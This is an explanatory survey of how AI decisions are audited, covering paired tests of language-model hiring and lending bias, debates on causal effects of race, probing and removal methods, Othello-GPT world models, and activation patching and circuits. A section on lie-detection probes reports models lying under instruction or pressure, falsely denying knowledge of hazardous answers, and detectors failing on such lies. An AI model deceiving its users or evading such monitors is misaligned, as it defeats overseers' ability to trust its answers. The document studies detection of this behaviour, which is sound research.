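Someone who suspects discrimination already knows which change to test. In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in Boston and Chicago in which invented résumés with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

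Gao and colleagues repeated the design with 14 language models in the role of hiring manager. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job advertisements, and only the names differed within a pair. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, even after a correction for the number of models tested.

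These prompts contained little beyond the job, the candidate and a request for a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps when they made the task more realistic. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When they added job locations and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

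The gaps were hard to predict. They disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, and came back when it also included one to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks wondered whether the language about diversity in Meta's text was responsible, but deleting it made little difference. Their prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, so the figures are not estimates for any real hiring system. They show that a model can pass a paired test in one setting and fail it in another with the same résumés.

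The results also depend on which sign of a group a test uses. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with a mention of an alumni group, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly white ones, though a college may also suggest prestige or region. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and other researchers, using 14.8 million prompts, found that different signs of the same group had only partly overlapping effects. It also reports that Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications that differed only by name, in hiring, lending and medical triage, and that none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked candidates mattered about as much as the names.

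*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a lending test close to the postcode example. The test used 8,373 pairs of files built from real mortgage applications in five US states. Both files in a pair had the same income, debts and loan, but one described a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population and the other a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four small open models tested denied the first kind of file significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the files that described Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0 percent of their counterparts that described mostly white ones. Telling the models to disregard the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gap.

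The prompts stated the minority share of the population as a percentage, which is a more direct sign than a postcode. The neighbourhood's relative income also changed slightly within each pair, which may account for some of the gap. Real lenders had denied all of the applications, so the gaps might differ among stronger applicants.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost the same denial rates for both versions. But when it denied both, it listed significantly more reasons for the minority neighbourhood in 12 of 15 comparisons by state and group. As with the overdetermined refusal, comparing decisions alone would miss the neighbourhood's influence. This influence matters in practice because applicants use the listed reasons to decide what to fix before they reapply.

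### An average gap and a single decision

Suppose that a tester runs n pairs. In b of them the model accepts only the white-named candidate, and in c it accepts only the Black-named one. The average gap is (b − c)/n. For GPT-3.5, Gao and colleagues counted b = 953 and c = 443, which gives 510/24,024, or 2.12 percent. To check that this isn't chance, they used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both candidates got the same answer:

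> (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If the model had no preference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5 percent of the time.

GPT-3.5 favoured white names on average, but swapping the names changed the outcome for only 5.8 percent of pairs, and in almost a third of those the Black-named candidate had the advantage. A rejected Black candidate therefore could not infer from the average that a white name would have helped. Joshi and colleagues describe this difference between interventions and counterfactuals.

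An average can also hide individual effects. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Each of the later models with no significant gap still gave different answers in at least 547 pairs.

A tester can give a model a rejected candidate's application again with only the name changed. The same test doesn't work on a human employer, who can't judge an application for the first time twice. If the model always chooses the most probable answer, so that chance plays no part, a different decision shows that the original one depended on the name.

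Karvonen and Marks give an example in which Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviewing Tamika Williams ("she/her") and rejected Todd Baker ("he/him") on the same résumé. Its written reasons mentioned neither race nor gender. The difference could be due to race, gender or something about those particular names, so the example doesn't establish that the decision depended on race. A tester could narrow down the cause by changing only the pronouns, and by trying several names from the same group to see how often the decision changes within it.

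### Whether race can change on its own

Calling the result of a paired test "the effect of race" assumes that race can change while everything else stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that this model of discrimination is wrong. Others had objected that nobody can reassign a person's race in an experiment, but Kohler-Hausmann's objection is about what race is and would apply even if such experiments were possible.

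Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the argument using Berkeley's graduate admissions in the 1970s, when programmes admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. The standard causal analysis separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through the choice of department, and treats the direct effect as discrimination. The analysis requires modularity, the assumption that one causal link can change while the others stay the same.

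Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and choice of department can be separated in this way. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category, rather than an effect of it. They compare sex to Catholicism. Attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have without them. A particular Catholic may skip Mass, but Mass is still part of what people understand Catholicism to be.

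One reply is that the relevant cause is the decision-maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change by changing a name. This seems to suit language models, which receive only a file. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about other things, such as their social class. They accept that tests for discrimination are possible, provided that researchers state and defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. Kohler-Hausmann similarly holds that "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, so a causal finding alone cannot establish discrimination.

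Mossé and colleagues reply that causal models can describe race at two levels. In their example, a bird pecks at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue requires changing its shade, for instance from crimson to cyan, so it would be a mistake to demand that the shade stay the same. Likewise, race may consist of lower-level facts, such as those about ancestry, names and neighbourhoods, and one changes race by changing some of them. The researcher has to specify which facts make up race, and that choice can change the verdict about discrimination.

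Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both the critics and many of their opponents wrongly assume that a causal effect must hold all else equal. Let y(z, v) be the decision about a person of race z with other traits v. An effect of race is any difference

> y(1, v) − y(0, v′).

Setting v = v′ keeps the other traits the same and gives the usual paired test. Letting v and v′ follow the typical traits of each group gives a different effect, which is just as causal. Researchers can also fix some traits and let others vary. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate when the other traits were typical of each group, but not when they were the same. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) also favours changing the linked traits along with the protected one, using a causal model of how they are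 connected.

Causal testing remains useful given these replies, but much of the critics' point stands because the data cannot determine which comparison to make. A paired test still shows that a decision depended on a name or a neighbourhood. The dispute is over whether that dependence covers everything people mean by an effect of race.

For the two-line rule, the measured effect of race depends on this choice. Race is not an input, so changing race alone never changes a decision, and the effect is zero. Suppose that, among applicants with high enough incomes, 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants live in listed postcodes. If income stays fixed but postcode varies with race, the effect is 30 percentage points. Both figures are correct, and choosing between them requires a view on whether the lender may treat people differently because of where they live.

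## What a model holds, uses and understands

Changing an applicant's file and rerunning the model shows how the decision depends on the file, but not the steps in between. Suppose a lender has deleted ethnicity from its data, and someone suspects that its model still infers ethnicity from postcodes. They could mean that an observer can read applicants' ethnicity from the model's activations, or that the model uses this information when it decides. A more ambitious claim is that the model understands its subject, including how neighbourhoods, incomes and debts are related. Researchers use probes to find out what can be read from activations, and they alter activations to find out what the model uses. They don't agree on what would establish understanding.

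### How a probe reads a property

A probe is a small classifier that reads a chosen property from a model's activations. To build one for ethnicity, an analyst would do the following:

1. Run the lender's model on many applicants whose ethnicity is known from another source, and record the activation h at one layer for each applicant.
2. Leave the model's parameters alone, and fit the probe's own parameters so that it predicts ethnicity from h.
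3. Test the probe on applicants who were not in its training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe, which is the simplest kind, as

> p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b).

Here A is a table of weights with one row for each label, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, the formula reduces to

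> p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where w · h means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is 0.82. One can picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe measures how far an activation lies in that direction.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang point out that if an activation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, including tasks the model never performs.

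Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. To test how much a probe could simply memorise, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary was given one of 45 tags at random. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

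| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to identify.

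*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike language, because the best possible model for one is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read a model with random parameters. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity doesn't cleanly separate their effects.

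Researchers still use the idea, with controls designed for the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separated internal states that led to success from states that led to failure. Success was more common at some positions in the sequence, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat the control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

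### Information the model does not need

Even a selective probe may find information that plays no part in the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of models only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from one of these models with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe of a similar model trained on mixed tenses scored 82.9 percent.

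Much of this information came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, which had been learned in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63 percent. That was still above chance, and it still barely depended on whether the training data had mixed tenses.

They also gave models the task of determining whether two invented strings began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

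A probe that reads ethnicity from the lender's model therefore doesn't show that ethnicity affects any decision.

### Removing a property

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses some information is to delete it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their method trains a linear probe for a property and then removes the probe's direction w from every activation:

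> h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

In the example above, w · h and w · w are both 2.5, so h′ = (2, −1) − (1.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −1.5). Now w · h′ = 0, as it is for every other altered activation, so the probe gives the same answer for everyone. A new probe may still detect the property in another direction, so the method repeats these steps until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations.

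Deleting anything from a network might damage it, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property removed | Accuracy of a probe for it (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
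| Where phrases begin | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, but removing this information did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate. In a harder version, which hid the word to be predicted from BERT, removing the information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer than the one they altered, so the result applies only to the later part of the network.

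### When removal goes wrong

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, including parts of speech, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. BERT got 14.6 percent of words right after targeted removal of parts of speech and 4.9 percent after random removal. By the original test, the large drop for parts of speech is therefore no evidence that BERT uses them.

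The method had removed too much. It applied 765 projections to activations only 768 numbers long, which left little for the rest of the network to use. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried a more precise method, which removes one direction for each of the 45 parts of speech. Each direction runs from the average activation for all other words to the average for words of that part of speech. Accuracy fell from 94.1 to 65.4 percent, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9 percent. So BERT does use parts of speech, but the first experiment greatly exaggerated how much its accuracy depends on them.

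Removal can also damage information that merely correlates with the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a model that predicts people's professions and a probe that reads gender from its activations. A standard kind of probe separates the two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a probe will give profession some weight if profession helps to separate the cases nearest the boundary, even when gender features alone would allow perfect accuracy.

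Here is an invented example. Suppose that an activation consists of a profession score and a gender score, and the model decides only by whether the profession score is positive. The gender probe has the slightly wrong weights (1, 2). Two people have the same profession score but different gender scores:

| Person | Activation before removal | Activation after removal | Decision before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
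| First | (0.5, 2) | (−0.4, 0.2) | Positive → negative |
| Second | (0.5, −2) | (1.2, −0.6) | Positive → positive |

The original model ignored gender, but after gender is "removed", the model treats the two people differently because of their gender. An analyst who saw the decision change might wrongly conclude that the original model had been using gender.

Removal can also be incomplete, because a later layer may be able to use traces that no linear probe can read. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of failure in BERT. The model had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". They altered the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, then used separate probes to measure completeness (C), which is how fully that information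 changed, and selectivity (S), which is how well other information survived, such as whether "keys" is plural. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. The reliability score, 2CS/(C + S), combines completeness and selectivity and is low if either is low.

None of the methods Canby and colleagues tested was reliable at every layer. Replacing a value, for example by switching singular to plural, was more reliable than removing it at every layer. They take this as a reason to doubt removal in particular rather than interventions in general. Their check also relies on probes, but they trained these on sentences in which one noun's number did not predict the other's, which deals with the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified.

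Even when an experiment removes only the intended property, it can fail to show what caused the behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that if removing either of two properties has the same effect on behaviour, the experiment can't determine which of them the model was using. Conversely, if the model holds the same information in two places and either is enough, removing one may change nothing, much as improving only the refused applicant's income would not have reversed the decision.

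Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the assumptions behind conclusions from such experiments. The concept must sit in a small part of the network, the removal must delete all of it, and the change in behaviour must result from losing the concept rather than from a side effect. They reviewed 30 papers on model internals, based mainly on titles and abstracts, and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions.

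### Probes for lying

A probe that detected lies would be valuable because a lie can look exactly like an honest answer. Researchers commonly define a model's lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. They need labelled examples to train a probe, and the labels are usually only a proxy for lying.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard method of training a probe. They told Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The same text followed either instruction, such as "The blue whale is the...", and they trained the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement was true.

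Natarajan and colleagues then tried this probe on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had instructions to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset where pressure in the prompt led the model to contradict facts it knew. Probes trained on each dataset separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did differ between honest and deceptive answers, but the probe trained on pretending did not reliably detect this difference.

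Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. Using the best overall wording raised the average score to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. They conclude that organisations should train probes for the particular kinds of deception that worry them.

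A probe's success on new topics can be misleading if the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe for truth can fail completely without any loss of information in the model. In each round of a game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. Training rewarded the model for telling the truth to an ally and giving the opposite value to a rival. The true value and the expected answer are always opposite with rivals but always the same with allies, so labels from conversations with allies cannot determine which of the two a probe learns to read.

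When Jayabahu trained a truth probe on allies and tested it on rivals, it scored an AUROC of 0.006, so it ranked almost every case the wrong way round. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. In a related experiment, two probes both had perfect accuracy on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals, so testing them only on allies would not have shown which one to trust.

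The problem also arises with larger models and more natural lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report that a standard probe scored 0.12 when Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions it could answer. They also tried a detector that contrasts the model's activations when it plays dishonest characters with those when it plays honest ones. Its scores improved after they added characters who conceal what they know, but mainly because it responded to the wording of a denial. In this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so someone could have scored 0.916 just by checking whether the answer was a denial.

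To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, the character-based detectors separated the two groups no better than random directions did. They also built a knowledge detector by attaching the same denials to 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then comparing the activations. This detector separated lies from identically worded honest answers on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers, none of the six detectors they evaluated caught half of the lies on any model.

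In each of these failures, the probe learned whatever feature separated its training examples, then failed when that feature no longer accompanied lying. Tests of a lie detector therefore need cases in which lying does not coincide with the features that usually accompany it, such as honest denials and truthful answers from a model playing a villain.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Showing that a model understands its subject would take more than showing that it holds and uses one piece of information. Researchers look for an internal model of the subject, a state that tracks the relevant facts even when the input doesn't state them. They also check whether the model's outputs depend on this state, and whether the model behaves correctly in unfamiliar cases, where memorised answers wouldn't help.

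Board games are convenient for such tests because the facts are simple and the researcher knows all of them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, such as "C5", without the rules or any description of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves.

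The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was still 0.02 percent. The move sequences in games opening with C5 were new to this copy, though some of the board positions can also arise from other openings.

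Li and colleagues next trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that earlier linear probes of Othello-GPT had failed because of their labels. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rules apply to each, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for black, white and empty. A probe can therefore fail because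 the researcher chose the wrong concept, even when the model holds the information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

To test whether the model used the board, both teams edited its activations. Nanda and colleagues did so by adding a probe's direction to the activation at each layer:

> x′ = x + αp

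Here p might be the direction for "mine" on a particular square, and α sets the size of the push. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72, when the model was still predicting moves for the original board, to 0.10. Li and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result even for edited boards that no legal game could reach. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says these experiments confirm that the model's representation of the board causally affects its predictions.

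The board explains only part of how the model predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first read the entire board correctly with the layer at which the model's predicted moves were first all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, the model may be able to rely on simpler cues. But editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model was still using it.

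### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

Other models predict just as well without a coherent picture of their subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn and did well on existing tests, including a probe for the current location.

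Vafa, Chen and colleagues then applied a stricter standard. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, and routes that end at different intersections should be distinguishable by the continuations they allow. The models often violated both conditions. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it included streets that do not exist. A model trained on the shortest routes also failed much more often when it was forced to take detours. By the same standard, an Othello model trained on random games had a coherent board, but one trained on championship games did not.

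In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that accurately predicted simulated planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They gave it some further training to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had already learned the law. The formula that best described its force predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The same approach suggested that Othello models may track only as much of the board as they need to find the legal moves, which fits the late-game shortcuts that Nanda and colleagues found.

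| Model | Internal model of the subject | Causal use | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, trained on random games | Yes, a readable board | Yes, edits change the moves as expected | Correct on new games and a withheld opening |
| Taxi directions | Readable location but no coherent map | Not tested | Poor after detours, if trained on shortest routes |
| Planetary orbits | No sign of Newton's law | Not tested | Correct on new orbits but not on forces |

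Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting all three criteria, but only for the task of finding legal moves. Its training never rewarded winning, so the experiments give no reason to think it can tell a good move from a bad one. The orbit model shows why it matters which unfamiliar cases a test includes, since the model would have passed any test made up only of more orbits.

### Whether internal structure is enough

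Philosophers disagree about whether meeting such criteria would amount to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that discoveries about the insides of language models make it increasingly hard to maintain that the models merely imitate patterns in text. The discoveries support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of what understanding is, so Beckmann and Queloz propose one that has several tiers instead of a yes-or-no test. They also accept that language models, unlike people, run many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. Othello-GPT's late-game shortcuts look like a small example of this.

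People use shortcuts like those too. An experienced Othello player may spot a legal move without surveying the whole board, and we would still say the player understands the game. Someone who thinks understanding requires a single unified grasp of a subject will still count the shortcuts as evidence against it. The taxi models' map is a more serious problem for the claim that a model understands, because the models' answers contradict one another.

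Another objection is that no internal structure would be enough for understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. A rule for keeping a running record of the situation under discussion would improve the answers, but on Searle's view the person would still understand no Chinese. Critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and records. If Searle is right, finding a board inside Othello-GPT could never settle whether the model understands the game, though on the critics' view it should count as evidence. Bender and Koller argued in 2020, on different grounds, that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

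Recent experiments help more with judging the evidence than with settling this disagreement of principle. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret value, so the probe that scored 1.000 may have been reading a retained copy of the input. When the model had to infer the value instead, a probe trained the same way did no better than chance through the first 16 layers. Reading a fact from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence of an internal model unless the model had to work the fact out. The Othello board meets this condition because the input lists only moves, and working out who owns a disc requires tracking every flip.

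The objection about meaning is also weakest for a subject like Othello. Only a disc's position and owner matter to the game, so a model that tracks both and applies the rules has little left to learn about what "disc" means. But a model might track how a word like "pain" in a medical record relates to diagnoses, drugs and doses as reliably as Othello-GPT tracks the board, and people would still disagree about whether it understood what the patient was complaining of.

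## How a decision was computed inside the model

We can show that a model uses a piece of information without knowing how. Two programs that implement the lender's rule could make identical decisions even if only one always reads the postcode, and we would need evidence about their internal steps to tell them apart. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this evidence.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm together with a mapping. The algorithm is a simpler procedure that produces the same behaviour as the network. The mapping specifies where in the network each step happens and which activations correspond to which values in the algorithm. In the paper's example, a vision model recognises rectangles using some parts that detect edges, others that detect right angles, and a final part that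 checks that there are four right angles. The network's activations must match the algorithm at every step. If some activations correspond to two edges, the activations that follow must correspond to whatever the algorithm computes from those edges.

### Activation patching

To find out where a step happens, researchers most often use activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with that from another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a model that completes sentences about landmarks. The experiment goes as follows:

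1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. This is the clean run, and the model predicts "Paris".
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in". This is the corrupted run, and the model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one. The rest of the network runs as usual.
4. Compare the three results.

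A convenient score for the comparison is the logarithm of how many times more probable "Paris" is than "Rome". Suppose that the score is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closed:

> (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75.

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Here "Rome" was about 2.7 times as probable as "Paris" in the corrupted run, and the patch made "Paris" about 7.4 times as probable as "Rome".

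Activation patching finds only the components that carry information that differs between the two prompts, so the result depends on the choice of prompts, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. Both prompts call for the name of a city, so a component that detects this will have nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

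### Circuits, features and graphs

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and their connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Makelov and colleagues describe one that Wang and other researchers found in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of their names. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John" as the next word. For sentences of this kind, it rates the name that isn't repeated about 33 times as likely as the repeated one, on average.

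According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the two names, detects which one is repeated and predicts the other. The circuit consists mainly of attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another's. Heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal that depends on where the repeated name first appeared. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

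A circuit describes how components work together, which patching them one at a time does not reveal. Researchers can test the whole circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

To describe what passes along a circuit, researchers need to divide activations into meaningful units. A single neuron (here, a hidden unit in the layers between the attention heads) often responds to several unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. A common explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of neuron activity.

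Researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate these patterns. A typical one turns an activation h into a longer list of features z, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

> z = max(0, Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training minimises

> |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ),

where the first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second pushes most of the features to zero. In an invented example, the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has features for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, or by setting only the third to 5. The penalty is 7λ in one case and 5λ in the other, so training favours using the third feature alone. If people find that this feature is active on texts about Paris, they label it "Paris".

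An attribution graph traces a single decision. Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its links show how much each feature adds to later features and to the output. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph might run from a "Dallas" feature through a "Texas" feature to the answer "Austin". If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the score for "Austin", the link between them has a value of 3. A refused applicant wants to know how the model reached one particular decision, so a graph is closer to what they need than a circuit, which describes how a model handles a type of task.

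The values of the links are computed from gradients, so they share the limits of gradients. They assume that other parts of the computation, such as the attention pattern, stay as they were in that run. The features also usually come from a second network that only approximates the model. Researchers therefore have to check the important links by intervening on the model itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the second network by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. They found that the neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

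### Backups and redundant parts

All these methods rely on interventions for their strongest evidence, and it is tempting to infer from "this intervention changed the output" that "this is how the model decided". Redundancy is one reason the inference can fail. Suppose that components P and Q each carry the answer, and the output score is whichever of their values is larger:

| Run | Value of P | Value of Q | Score |
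|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Corrupted, with P from the clean run | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Clean, with P from the corrupted run | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Either P or Q alone is enough to produce the answer, as with the two grounds for refusing the loan applicant. Putting the clean value of P into the corrupted run therefore has a normalised effect of 1, and so does patching Q the same way. Putting the corrupted value of P into the clean run changes nothing, because Q still produces the answer. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that P accounts for the whole answer, and the last that P is irrelevant.

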